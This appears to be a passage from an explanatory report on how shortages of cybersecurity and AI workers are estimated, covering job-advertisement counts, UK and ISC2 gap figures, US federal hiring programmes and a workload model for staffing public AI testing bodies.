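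| National Labor Exchange results for "cybersecurity" | Summer 2024 | 19,000 | Hogan and colleagues |
| Indeed results for "cyber security" | One day, February 2024 | 13,701 | NCSES |

One vacancy can produce several advertisements, because employers use more than one website and list remote jobs in more than one city. Hogan and colleagues also describe "evergreen" advertisements, which stay open indefinitely, and "ghost" advertisements, which companies use to collect CVs but may never hire from. Broad search terms also pick up jobs in which security is a minor duty. The invented example below shows how these effects combine.

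| What the employer is looking for | Security vacancies | Advertisements | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One remote security analyst, advertised in four cities | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| One security engineer, advertised on two sites | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CVs for security jobs that may open later | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two network administrators who know some data security, advertised separately | 0 | 2 | 2 |
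| One software developer who knows some data security | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Removing duplicates cuts the count from ten to six, still three times the number of security vacancies. Three of the four remaining extra advertisements are for real jobs, and whether they belong in the count depends on how security work is defined. The count can also be too low, because one advertisement may cover several vacancies and some employers hire without advertising.

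The choice of search term can affect the number of results more than any of this. In February 2024, Indeed returned 115,695 results for "data security", eight times as many as for "cyber security". LinkedIn returned 1,989 for "data security", far fewer than for "cyber security". The sites do not disclose how their search engines work, so NCSES could not explain the difference.

The number of workers also varies with the definition. The NCSES report estimated the American security workforce at between 164,000 and 3,492,000, depending on the data source and on whether it counted only information security analysts or everyone in nine computer occupations. CyberSeek uses a definition between these two, which gave 1.18 million workers in 2023. Comparing its job advertisements with the much smaller number of information security analysts in BLS data would therefore greatly exaggerate the shortage.

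An independent estimate gives some support to the middle of that range. *What is the Cyber Jobs dataset?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a machine learning model that searched LinkedIn profiles for security jobs and found about 1.38 million current workers in the United States. That was within roughly 2 percent of ISC2's estimate and 10 percent of CyberSeek's. But these figures count people already working in security, so their agreement doesn't show how many more workers employers would hire.

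CyberSeek's partners have also used the advertisements to estimate a shortage. Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) reports 663,434 advertisements in a year, "69 workers for every 100 job openings" and a shortfall of 466,225. These figures are inconsistent as described, because 69 workers for every 100 advertised openings would mean a shortfall of about 206,000. The published shortfall makes sense only if the ratio compares the 1.1 million people already working in security with all security jobs, filled and unfilled.

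An earlier release, Lightcast's *New Cyberseek™ Data Show US is Short Nearly 530,000 Cybersecurity Workers*, reports 755,743 advertisements for 2022. In both releases the shortage is 70 percent of the number of advertisements, so Lightcast probably calculates the shortage mainly from that number. If so, duplicate advertisements and broad keywords would inflate both figures.

CyberSeek used to publish a different ratio, so comparisons over time can be misleading. During the pandemic, NIST reported 1.8 existing security workers for every opening, compared with 3.7 for all jobs. By that older measure, the 2023 ratio was about 1.7, almost unchanged. The 0.69 figure for 2023 uses the newer measure, and comparing it with the earlier 1.8 would wrongly suggest that the shortage had become much worse.

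The number of cybersecurity job advertisements has fluctuated widely. CompTIA's *300,000-plus cybersecurity job postings over 12-month period* gives 301,873 for the year to March 2018, and NIST gives 769,736 for the year to September 2022. The number then fell by about 41 percent, to roughly 457,000 in the year to April 2024, before rising to 514,359. A planner who had sized a degree course to the 2022 peak would have seen the market shrink before the first students graduated.

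Different databases can show opposite trends. CyberSN counted 26 percent fewer American advertisements in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) cites an industry consortium that found growth over the past year in both senior and junior security roles across the G7. The periods and countries differ, but the United States is the largest labour market in the G7, so at least one of the counts is probably a poor guide to hiring. CyberSeek's figures cannot show which, because in November 2026 its home page, *Empowering Careers in Cybersecurity*, still showed data for the year to April 2025.

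Hogan and colleagues reviewed 12 sources of this kind, including CyberSeek and ISC2, and found none that met US federal standards for statistical data. For some, they could not see the raw data or a detailed method, so they could not judge whether the figures were objective. The figures may still be right, but a government quoting them cannot check them.

### Why the UK estimate fell

The UK government publishes an annual survey of cybersecurity skills, and in 2022 it began to estimate a national "workforce gap". Despite the name, this is a shortage estimate. The researchers compare the number of people the labour market requires in a year with the number who enter it, whereas ISC2 asks how many people organisations need.

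| Edition | Estimated yearly shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14,100 |
| 2023 | 11,200, later given as 11,100 |
| 2024 | 3,500 |
| 2025 | 3,800 |

The two methods give very different estimates of the shortage in similar labour markets. ISC2's American gap for 2023 equals 36 percent of its estimate of the US workforce. The British shortfall of 3,800 is less than 3 percent of a workforce that the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) puts at 143,000.

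The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2023* attributes the first drop largely to slower growth in the cybersecurity sector. The 2025 edition adds that the supply of skills was increasing while demand continued to slow. For example, the number of cybersecurity graduates rose by about 20 percent between academic years 2021/22 and 2022/23.

Like other shortage estimates, the cybersecurity shortfall is the difference between two large numbers, so its percentage change can exaggerate the change in the number of people required. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024), from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), reports that the country required about 11,600 people in 2023 and gained about 8,100, which left a shortfall of 3,500. The 2022 estimate put the shortfall at about 14,100. If 8,100 people had also entered in the year it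 covered, the requirement would have been 22,200, and it would have fallen by 48 percent while the shortfall fell by 75 percent. If fewer people entered in the earlier year, which is likely given the growth in graduates, the requirement fell by even less.

The estimate dropped by 7,700 between the 2023 and 2024 editions, just under 6 percent of the roughly 136,000 people then working in the field. A modest slowdown, with employers planning to expand by 6 percentage points less than the year before, would be enough to explain that drop. The market therefore probably did slow, but a good part of the steepness of the fall comes from calculating the estimate by subtraction.

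Adding the four estimates together gives about 32,500 missing workers, but this overstates the shortage because some employers that failed to hire in 2021 will since have trained existing staff, paid an outside supplier or dropped the plan. DSIT warned in 2024 that the total shortage was still growing because unmet demand from earlier years accumulates. If so, hiring should also have become harder each year, but the share of vacancies that employers called hard to fill fell from 44 percent in the 2022 edition to 37 percent in the next.

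Job advertisements alone would have suggested that the shortage grew over the same period. The 2023 edition counted 160,035 cybersecurity job postings in a year, 30 percent more than the year before, but its shortage estimate fell by a fifth. Postings outnumbered the entire cybersecurity workforce, so most cannot have been for additional jobs that stayed empty.

*Nine basic security tasks* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in the latest edition, published on 29 September 2026, 57 percent of British businesses, or about 808,000, were not confident about at least one of nine basic tasks, up from 49 percent a year earlier. The tasks include removing malware, setting up a firewall and making backups. Among large businesses, the figure was 24 percent. A small firm that can't configure a firewall needs some training or a competent supplier, and would rarely hire a specialist. A government could easily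 mistake this skills figure for a shortage of 808,000 workers, although skills gaps and worker shortages can rise or fall independently.

### Pay, unfilled posts and jobs for beginners

If employers cannot find enough security staff at the going wage, jobs should stay open longer than usual, pay should rise, and employers should start hiring less experienced people.

Experienced workers do seem scarce. The NCSES report found unemployment of only 1 to 2 percent among American cybersecurity workers, and CyberSeek reported in 2025 that recruitment took 21 percent longer than average. But slow recruitment could mean either that employers are struggling to find anyone or that they are waiting for an ideal candidate.

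The evidence on pay and budgets points to weaker demand. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 39 percent of respondents reported hiring freezes and 34 percent reported promotion freezes, and ISC2 lists stagnant wages among the reasons for low morale. The share who thought their team had the right number of people rose from 30 to 34 percent. These are staff impressions, not payroll data, but employers competing for scarce workers would be unlikely to freeze hiring and promotions or let wages stagnate.

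Only 9.5 percent of the advertisements that CyberSN counted in the first nine months of 2026 were for entry-level jobs, a rate of about 30,000 a year. American colleges awarded about 25,000 degrees and certificates in computer security in 2022, and about 259,000 in all the subjects that can lead to a security career. Most of those graduates will look for other work, but even a small fraction of them would greatly increase the competition for entry-level jobs. SC Media's figures suggest that junior roles are becoming scarcer relative to senior ones, with senior roles up by 65 percent and junior ones by 5.9 percent.

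The NCSES report therefore questions whether the United States lacks new entrants, and suggests that unclear routes into the profession are part of the problem. If a government responded to a large shortage figure by funding more undergraduate degrees, it could add to a surplus of beginners and do little for employers who want ten years' experience. Creating more junior jobs would help more in the long run, because beginners need those jobs to gain experience.

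*Hackers Wanted*, a 2014 RAND Corporation study, predicted that the labour market would ease the shortage of security professionals. The number of American degrees and certificates in computer security rose by 271 percent between 2012 and 2022. In ISC2's surveys, the main reason for staff shortages changed from a lack of suitable candidates in 2023 to a lack of money in 2024. Both changes are consistent with the market adjusting. But demand also grew quickly, with job advertisements more than doubling between 2018 and 2022, and low unemployment suggests that the adjustment is incomplete for experienced staff. Government programmes also paid for some of the training, so the growth in supply was not due to the market alone.

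### Need that nobody has funded

ISC2 argues that an organisation that cuts its security budget still needs the same number of staff because it faces the same attackers. This is a reasonable answer to critics who say ISC2's workforce gap counts jobs that do not exist. In the 2025 survey, 72 percent of respondents agreed that cutting security staff significantly increases the risk of a breach. The 2024 survey found that 22 percent of organisations with skills gaps had suffered a serious breach in the previous year, compared with 17 percent of all those willing to answer.

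An economic argument also supports this position. When a hospital loses its patients' records, the patients bear much of the harm, so the hospital may spend less on security than would be best for everyone. Funded demand for security staff would then be too low, and a figure based on vacancies would leave out the jobs that should have been funded. Such a shortfall from a social goal is a legitimate reason for a government to act.

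Security staff are not necessarily the right people to set the staffing goal. They see the risks more clearly than their employers do, but they do not have to choose between hiring another analyst and hiring another nurse. ISC2 asks how many people an organisation requires without mentioning what they would cost. At an assumed $50,000 per worker, closing the 2024 gap would cost about $238 billion a year. Breach figures do not prove that more staff would help either, because poorly run organisations may have both more breaches and more skills gaps.

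Need and funded demand also call for different remedies. Suppose a hospital has ten security staff, a budget for 12 and a security manager who believes it needs 15. Its workforce gap is five, but it has only two vacancies. If the government trains five people for it, three will have no job there. The hospital could hire them only if it received a larger budget or a regulator required it to employ more staff. Training would help fill the two vacancies if the hospital is willing to hire newly qualified people.

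## Governments' plans for their own technical staff

A government planning its own workforce has an advantage over a forecaster such as BLS because it sets the budget and does the hiring. It can still miss a headcount target if it misjudges how many people the work requires, does not fund the posts, or cannot fill funded posts. Vacancies help to show which of these happened. An agency has a hiring problem if its funded posts stay empty, and it lacks money or approved posts if its staff are overworked but it has no vacancies. A wrong estimate of need usually shows only after the agency has filled its posts and people have too little work or too much.

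American agencies have mostly fallen short of their plans for technical staff because they hired slowly, not because few people applied. In 2025 the government cut many of the technical jobs it had been trying to fill, so its estimates of how many staff it needs have had few real tests.

### Cyber Command's 133 teams

In 2013, the US Defense Department began building its Cyber Mission Force, a planned 133 teams under US Cyber Command, to defend its networks and support military operations. A department official told a Senate committee that the teams would have nearly 6,200 people and be ready in fiscal year 2018, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. *Air Force Cyber Mission Force teams reach full operational capability* (Biermann, 2018) gives the exact deadline as 30 September 2018.

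The command met its target more than four months early. On 17 May 2018 it announced, in *Cyber Mission Force achieves Full Operational Capability* (2018), that all 133 teams had qualified. To qualify, a team needed an approved plan of operations, a high percentage of trained and certified staff, and proof that it could perform its mission in an exercise. But by November 2018 many teams no longer had all the trained staff they needed and fell below the command's readiness standards, according to GAO's *DOD Training* (2019).

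The number of teams had also been a poor measure of staffing at an earlier stage. DefenceTalk reports that the force had about 5,000 people when all 133 teams reached "initial" capability. That was about 38 people per team instead of the planned 47, so the force was still a fifth smaller than planned.

To keep every post filled, a force needs people in training as well as people in teams. If each member trains for a year and then serves in a team for three years, the armed services must replace about 2,070 people a year to keep 6,200 posts filled. They therefore need about 2,070 people in training at any time, and about 8,270 people in all. GAO found that the services' training plans did not state how many people they needed to train. The Defense Department had corrected this by 2022, and Cyber Command now emphasizes continuing readiness more than milestones.

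Cyber Command had recruited enough people to meet its original target of 133 teams, so its main difficulty was keeping those teams trained. The department has since added 12 teams and plans two more, according to DefenseScoop's *12 of 14 new cyber mission force teams now established*. It may have underestimated the need in 2013, or the threats may have grown.

### Homeland Security's special hiring system

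The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had much more trouble hiring. In *Testimony of Eric Hysen* (2024), its chief information officer told Congress that DHS had more than 8,000 cybersecurity staff and nearly 2,000 vacancies, which means about one post in five was empty.

DHS had already built a new personnel system to fix this, the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which opened in November 2021. It lets the department pay above the normal federal scale, test applicants' skills and keep a pool of people it has already assessed. DHS aimed to make 150 job offers by the end of the first fiscal year, in September 2022. The table combines Hysen's figures with those in two Nextgov/FCW articles, *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022) and *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023).

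| Date | People hired through the system | Others in progress |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4 | 17 had accepted and were awaiting background checks |
| April 2023 | 80 | |
| May 2024 | 189 | More than 345 offers made since the launch |

A shortage of experts in the labour market can't explain most of the shortfall. By May 2024 DHS had received nearly 25,000 applications and had more than 1,000 assessed candidates in its pool, enough to fill half the vacancies if their skills had matched. A department official had blamed the labour market, telling Government Executive (2022) that only so many Americans could do some of this work at an expert level. That may be true of a few specialities.

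Hysen gave the more convincing explanation that the department had taken too long to design and launch the system, and that security vetting sometimes determined how quickly people could start after that. CBS News' *Cybersecurity agency's top recruits decimated by DOGE cuts* reports that one specialist waited 13 months between her offer letter and her first day. If everyone had waited that long, DHS could have made all 150 offers on the day the system opened and still had nobody at work when the fiscal year ended. A target that counted people at work rather than offers would have revealed this delay.

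DHS could hire faster by other routes. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). Only 142 people at CISA in early 2025 had come through the special system, about one for every 15 the agency had added. Not all of the others were cyber specialists, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much faster the ordinary routes were. Hysen put the special system's two-year retention rate at 94 percent, compared with 80 percent in the technology industry.

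Recruits hired through the special system were unusually easy to dismiss, however, because they served a three-year probation. In February 2025 the new administration fired 130 probationary staff at CISA. The agency did not disclose how many had come through the special system, but a former CISA personnel officer told CBS News that nearly everyone hired that way was on probation. About 774 CISA employees also took buyouts that year. The firings and buyouts removed up to about 900 people, equal to two fifths of the number the agency had added since 2021. These losses followed from a political decision to shrink the agency, so they do not show whether the earlier estimate of need was right.

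CISA then decided to rely more on the special system. After an audit found that the agency had mismanaged its retention bonuses, which added 10 to 25 percent to salaries, it planned to end them by 30 September 2026 and use the special system to recruit and retain cyber staff. More than 70 percent of employees in its cybersecurity division received the bonuses, a person familiar with the plan told Cybersecurity Dive, and existing staff had to compete again for a job under the special system. The same person thought the change was right but doubted that CISA could move so many people in under a year.

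### The missing forecast of AI staff

Congress tried to make agencies plan ahead for AI staffing through the AI in Government Act of 2020. The act required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for federal agencies, to identify the skills that AI work requires and to create or update a job series (the federal personnel system's version of an occupational code) for it. OPM also had to count the AI positions in each agency and forecast how many there would be in two and five years.

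The deadline was July 2022. In December 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommended that OPM complete the job series, the count and the forecast. Two months later, OPM said it had finished the count and the forecast, but GAO had seen no documents to show it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). By May 2024, GAO accepted that both existed but kept its recommendation open because there was still no job series. OPM now lists its corrective actions as complete in the *Appendix* to its budget papers.

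No public version of the forecast seems to have appeared by late 2026. In *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024), OPM said only that it had completed the forecast and coordinated it separately. A two-year forecast made by early 2024 has reached its target date, but outsiders cannot compare it with the number of people agencies employ.

OPM resisted a single AI job series because it thought one would be "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions". It argued that AI work draws on several disciplines and that agencies need economists, engineers and IT specialists who can do it. NSF estimates support this. In March 2023 the government's data science series had only 322 people, about 148 of whom did AI work. The IT management series had about 1,287 AI workers, although they made up only 1.4 percent of its staff. A new AI series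 would have had to take most of its members from existing series, and this reclassification would have looked like rapid growth.

The U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) allowed agencies to add "Artificial Intelligence" in brackets to an existing job title. This keeps people in their own profession but makes AI staff harder to count. An employee may have the title only if AI takes up most of the job, but OPM's guidance treats a position as AI work if AI takes up at least 25 percent of the employee's time. A statistician who spends 30 percent of the week on AI would therefore be in an AI position but would not qualify for the title.

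Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Nextgov/FCW that without a forecast and a job series, the government's AI hiring might be short-lived. Experience with cybersecurity suggests that job codes alone would not have solved the problem. Congress required codes for federal cyber positions in 2015, but four years later most of the 24 agencies GAO reviewed had miscategorized some of them. In 2025 GAO found that most agencies still lacked good information on the size and cost of their cyber workforce. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports that only one of six selected agencies used the dashboard OPM manages for planning cyber staff, and that OPM didn't use it either. OPM also has fewer people to improve such data, since its staff fell 35 percent between December 2024 and March 2026, according to GAO (2026).

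### Three ways to count federal AI workers

The best public estimate comes from a report Congress ordered from NSF on whether to fund AI scholarships for students who would then work in government. NSF defined AI workers as people who have or use AI skills or do AI tasks, whatever their job title. No official count of these workers existed, so NSF used three methods to estimate their number.

NSF's first method was to use certain job series as a rough stand-in for the AI workforce. This is simple, but it includes many people who do no AI work and leaves out many who do. Five of the series NSF lists, covering data science, computer science, mathematics and statistics, had 15,644 employees. By NSF's second method, only about 1,700 of them were AI workers, and they made up less than a quarter of all civilian AI workers.

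For the second method, NSF searched federal job advertisements from 2022 and 2023 for AI keywords. It calculated the share of advertisements in each series that contained a keyword, then multiplied that share by the number of people in the series. For example, about 46 percent of the advertisements for data scientists mentioned AI, which gives 148 of the 322 employees. NSF had no advertisements for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so it extrapolated from the civilian figures. It then repeated the calculation with longer lists of keywords.

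| Keywords | Civilian staff | Total, with military and intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 7,434 | 10,444 |
| AI or data | 28,595 | 41,012 |
| AI, data, software or computing | 62,734 | 88,131 |

The widest definition gives more than eight times as many people as the narrowest. (The civilian and military figures in NSF's table add up to 39,308, slightly less than the middle total, so either the total is too high or one of the figures is too low.) NSF thought its count was too low because it had missed some relevant advertisements. The count could also be too high, because new jobs probably mention AI more often than jobs filled years ago.

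The third method used professional profiles collected by Lightcast, which NSF used mainly to describe AI workers' skills and education. Most had at least a bachelor's degree, in subjects including engineering, mathematics and business as well as computing, so counting only graduates with AI degrees would miss many potential recruits.

NSF estimated that the federal AI workforce had between 10,444 and 16,809 people in 2023. It then projected how many AI workers the government would employ and how many civilians it would need to hire in 2028.

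| Scenario | Growth, 2023–28 | AI workers in 2028 | Civilian hires needed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 17.6% | 12,282 to 19,767 | 726 to 1,082 |
| Accelerated | 100% | 20,888 to 33,618 | 2,304 to 3,437 |

The highest hiring figure is nearly five times the lowest, mostly because of the assumed growth rate. Neither rate is based on evidence about federal work. The moderate rate is half the growth that BLS projects over ten years for data scientists in the whole economy, and the accelerated rate assumes that the workforce will double. NSF rightly called both scenarios hypothetical, and an agency could not use them to decide how many people it needs.

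The figures are more useful for showing how much of the hiring would replace staff who leave. They imply that about 5 percent of AI staff leave each year. At the low end of the moderate scenario, roughly 460 of the 726 people hired in 2028 would replace someone who had left, and about 270 would add to the workforce.

NSF concluded that demand for people with master's degrees and doctorates would far exceed the number likely to join the government. It recommended a scholarship programme that it would run itself, so it had an interest in a high estimate, as it had in 1987. To estimate supply, NSF assumed that graduates would enter federal service at about the same rate as in the past. A gap calculated this way may mean that the government recruits too small a share of graduates, not that universities train too few. In that case, better pay or faster hiring could help as much as scholarships.

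### The AI hiring drive and the departures of 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to recruit more AI staff. By April 2024 they had hired over 150 AI experts, and the White House hoped to have 500 by 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* reports that the total was around 250 after a year.

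The case for the drive rested partly on a survey of 161 employees at 36 agencies, which the NSF report describes. More than half of them thought their organisation lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI systems. Like ISC2's workforce gap, this result measures what staff believed their employers needed, not how many posts an agency should fund.

Candidates were again plentiful in early 2024, when applications for AI and related federal jobs were more than double those in the same months of recent years. DHS received over 6,000 applications for the 50 positions planned in its new AI Corps. By June 2024, seven members had started work and another 19 were going through the entry process.

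GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that agencies had met all 13 of the requirements examined from the early stages of the hiring drive, such as setting up a task force and issuing guidance on pay. An agency could complete all of these steps without filling a post.

Agencies recruited about 21 people a month in the first year, but recruitment slowed from 150 people in about the first six months to 100 in the next six. Even at the first year's average rate, they would have had about 480 by the end of fiscal 2025, in September, just short of the goal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody can know whether the drive would have met the goal.

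Almost 20,000 technology employees then left the government under the administration's cuts in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). That is about 80 people for each one hired in the drive's first year. GAO found that the tax agency alone lost 63 employees who had been working on AI, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026).

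The work did not shrink in the same way. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. Some of those systems may save labour, and one "use" can be anything from a chatbot to a tool that selects tax returns for audit. The total therefore does not show how many specialists agencies need, but it gives no sign that they needed fewer.

Agencies had also not worked out how the 2025 departures had affected their technical staff. In January 2026, the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* still called for workforce plans that would analyse this effect and state how many technical posts agencies had to fill over the next two years.

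### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, while agencies were still absorbing those losses, OPM launched the US Tech Force to recruit software engineers and other technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two-year terms. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the first 1,000 might be hired as soon as the end of March 2026.

By late May the programme had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started work, according to its director (FedScoop, 2026). He said that new government hires take time to start, and set a new goal of 300 to 500 workers by the end of the summer. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that about 500 were at work in mid-November. Kupor said the programme was going really well, but 500 was roughly half of the initial goal, according to *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (Alder, 2026).

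Both descriptions are reasonable. The Tech Force brought in twice as many people in 11 months as the AI hiring drive had in a year, although the two recruited for different jobs. The original timetable was the weak part of the plan, since it was already clear from the DHS hiring system that a new federal programme was unlikely to put 1,000 people to work in under four months.

Short appointments will also limit the programme's size. If everyone stays for two years, the government must recruit 500 people a year to keep a force of 1,000. At the present pace of about 545 recruits a year, the Tech Force would level off at around 1,090 people, or fewer if some leave early. That would replace about one in 18 of the technology workers who left in 2025, mostly with less experienced people.

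The Tech Force's target of 1,000 hires is hard to interpret as an estimate of need, because the government is seeking them after pushing out almost 20,000 technologists. It may believe it had too many before, or the wrong kind. If that is correct, 1,000 could be enough, but if the departures left important work undone, agencies would still be short of staff even after the Tech Force met its target.

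### Hiring before the work arrives

Slow hiring is a reason to start early, but an agency that does so may end up with people it does not need. This happened to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. After 2005 it expanded to review an expected wave of applications for new reactors. The applications came, covering more than two dozen reactors, but most did not lead to construction, and the commission later shrank. Only two of the reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have started up.

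An agency with surplus staff pays them until they leave or find other work. The commission recovers most of its budget through fees, so companies that already ran reactors paid much of that cost. But a regulator without trained reviewers can delay projects worth billions of dollars or approve a design it does not properly understand.

An invented example shows when hiring early is prudent. An agency thinks there is a 25 percent chance that companies will apply to use a new technology in three years. Reviewing the applications would take 100 specialists, who need three years' training and together cost $20 million a year. If the applications arrive and the agency has no specialists, the delay will cost the applicants $300 million. If it hires the specialists and no applications arrive, it will have wasted their pay.

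| Decision | Loss if applications arrive | Loss if they do not | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $300 million | $0 | $75 million |
| Hire now, release surplus staff after three years | $0 | $60 million | $45 million |
| Hire now, release surplus staff after eight years | $0 | $160 million | $120 million |
| The same, but half of the staff do other useful work throughout | $0 | $80 million | $60 million |

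Hiring now is the better choice if the agency can release surplus staff after three years, even though it will probably not need the extra staff. Critics who looked only at the result would call the expansion a mistake three times out of four. If the agency takes eight years to shrink, waiting is better unless a good share of the staff can do other work in the meantime.

The case for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hiring therefore depends on what other work the staff could do, as well as on its forecast of applications. The case is stronger for engineers who could also inspect existing reactors than for specialists in designs that nobody built. A body that tests AI models would face a similar choice if it considered hiring experts in a kind of system that companies might never release.

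## Planning the staff of public bodies that test and oversee advanced AI

Like the nuclear regulator, bodies that test AI models must choose between hiring early and hiring late, but they have far fewer people. The British and American bodies are so small that one new law or one busy month can change how many people they need.

### Planned and actual staff

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government created in November 2023, is among the largest public bodies that test and oversee advanced AI. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and £360 million in government funding. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so its total may be well above the newspaper's figure. Its job advertisement *Technical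 Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which had a deadline of 30 August 2026, shows that it was still recruiting.

The American counterpart, part of NIST, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, comparing American systems with foreign ones, and helping industry write voluntary standards.

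Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI and almost six times its funding. If UK AISI has about 100 staff, CAISSI has at most about 33. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the British budget at eight times the American one. The two ratios differ mainly because Transformer adds a government loan to CAISSI's $10 million a year, for a total of $15 million. Both imply that UK AISI spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

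NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives staff numbers, in full-time equivalents, only for NIST's whole AI programme, which includes CAISSI. A full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year, so two full-time employees who each start halfway through the year count as one.

| Fiscal year | Authorised posts | Full-time equivalents | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
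| 2025, actual | 81 | 67 | $51.0 million |
| 2026, enacted | 93 | 82 | $56.0 million |
| 2027, requested | 127 | 111 | $73.0 million |

All 34 extra posts in the 2027 request are for CAISSI, whose budget would rise from $11 million to $27 million. (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, say $28 million, apparently because they include an adjustment for inflation.)

In 2025 NIST's AI programme had 83 percent as many full-time equivalents as authorised posts, the same ratio as across all of NIST's laboratory programmes. Whatever kept posts empty probably affected chemists and engineers just as much, so the shortfall is weak evidence that AI specialists are especially hard to hire.

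An earlier plan seems to have failed for lack of money. In March 2024, NIST asked for an additional 44 posts and $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards (NIST, 2024). Its whole AI programme received $51.0 million in fiscal 2025, so unless the programme previously had almost no budget, Congress did not fund most of the increase.

The 2027 plan has also started badly. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated the day before the fiscal year began, describes six teams and says none is hiring. Transformer reports that a House budget rule limits the increase one current bill can authorise, so CAISSI would get $20 million under that bill. If Congress gave CAISSI that amount and NIST cut the planned posts in proportion, about 19 of the 34 would remain.

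CAISI has also been losing people and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press story. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Those three could be a tenth of the staff. Most of these changes follow from political decisions, which no workload forecast would have predicted.

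### Do the lessons from national forecasts apply?

There is a good argument that BLS's errors have little bearing on a body of this size. BLS tries to predict the decisions of millions of employers, while the size of UK AISI depends largely on one government's budget. If ministers pay for 200 posts at salaries that attract enough people, the institute will eventually have about 200 staff, whatever happens to national employment.

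An oversight body can also learn about its future workload by asking the few companies that build the most advanced models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing models before release. The companies must give CAISI some notice to arrange those tests. BLS has no similar way to find out how many security analysts each hospital will want in ten years.

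However, a government that sets the number of posts still has to guess how many it needs. Companies decide how many models to release and when, the work each model requires depends on what it can do, and the supply of evaluators depends on what other employers pay. Estimating all three takes the same kind of judgement as estimating staffing patterns, where BLS analysts made most of their errors, usually by expecting too little change. Surprises also affect a small body more. One new developer could add a tenth to the work of a 30-person team, but would hardly affect a national occupation.

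BLS's mean error of about a third for small occupations describes employment across the whole economy after 12 years, so it isn't a sound basis for adding a third to an agency's headcount target. The causes of past forecasting errors are more relevant, because all of them can occur in an oversight body. Forecasters assumed gradual change, agencies counted approved posts as if they were filled, and organisations that wanted more staff or money produced high estimates of need.

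### A simple workload model

A planner can start from the work instead of from last year's headcount:

Evaluators needed = (models per year × person-days per model) ÷ working days per evaluator

A person-day is one person's work for one day. In an example with invented inputs, a body tests 12 models a year, each model takes 400 person-days, and each evaluator has 200 days a year for testing after leave, training and meetings. Testing takes 12 × 400 = 4,800 person-days a year, so the body needs 4,800 ÷ 200 = 24 evaluators.

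A staff of 24 evaluators is enough only if the models arrive evenly. Suppose three arrive in one 30-day window, which contains 21 working days. Testing them fully takes 1,200 person-days, so finishing within the window would require about 57 evaluators. The 24 evaluators can supply only 504 person-days in that time. They could do 42 percent of the planned testing on each model, or test all three fully in 50 working days and finish about six weeks late.

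Bunching of this kind would be normal. If releases came at random and averaged one a month, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one month in a year with three or more releases, even though the chance in any particular month would be 8 percent. Bunching would be even more likely if companies hurried to match a competitor's release.

A 30-day window is also realistic. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI (cited in Budd 2026, a senator's letter to two White House officials) calls for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Companies could give less time.

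The next table varies the work per model and the number of models. All figures are evaluators, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Person-days per model | 12 models a year | 24 models a year | Three models in 21 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 24 | 29 |
| 400 | 24 | 48 | 57 |
| 600 | 36 | 72 | 86 |

The average need ranges from 12 to 72, and none of the inputs is extreme. Between April and August 2026, the American government tested or made decisions about at least six named models: DeepSeek V4, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. That is about 14 a year, and the count includes no models from Google, Microsoft or xAI. Z.ai released its two models 59 days apart, according to NIST.

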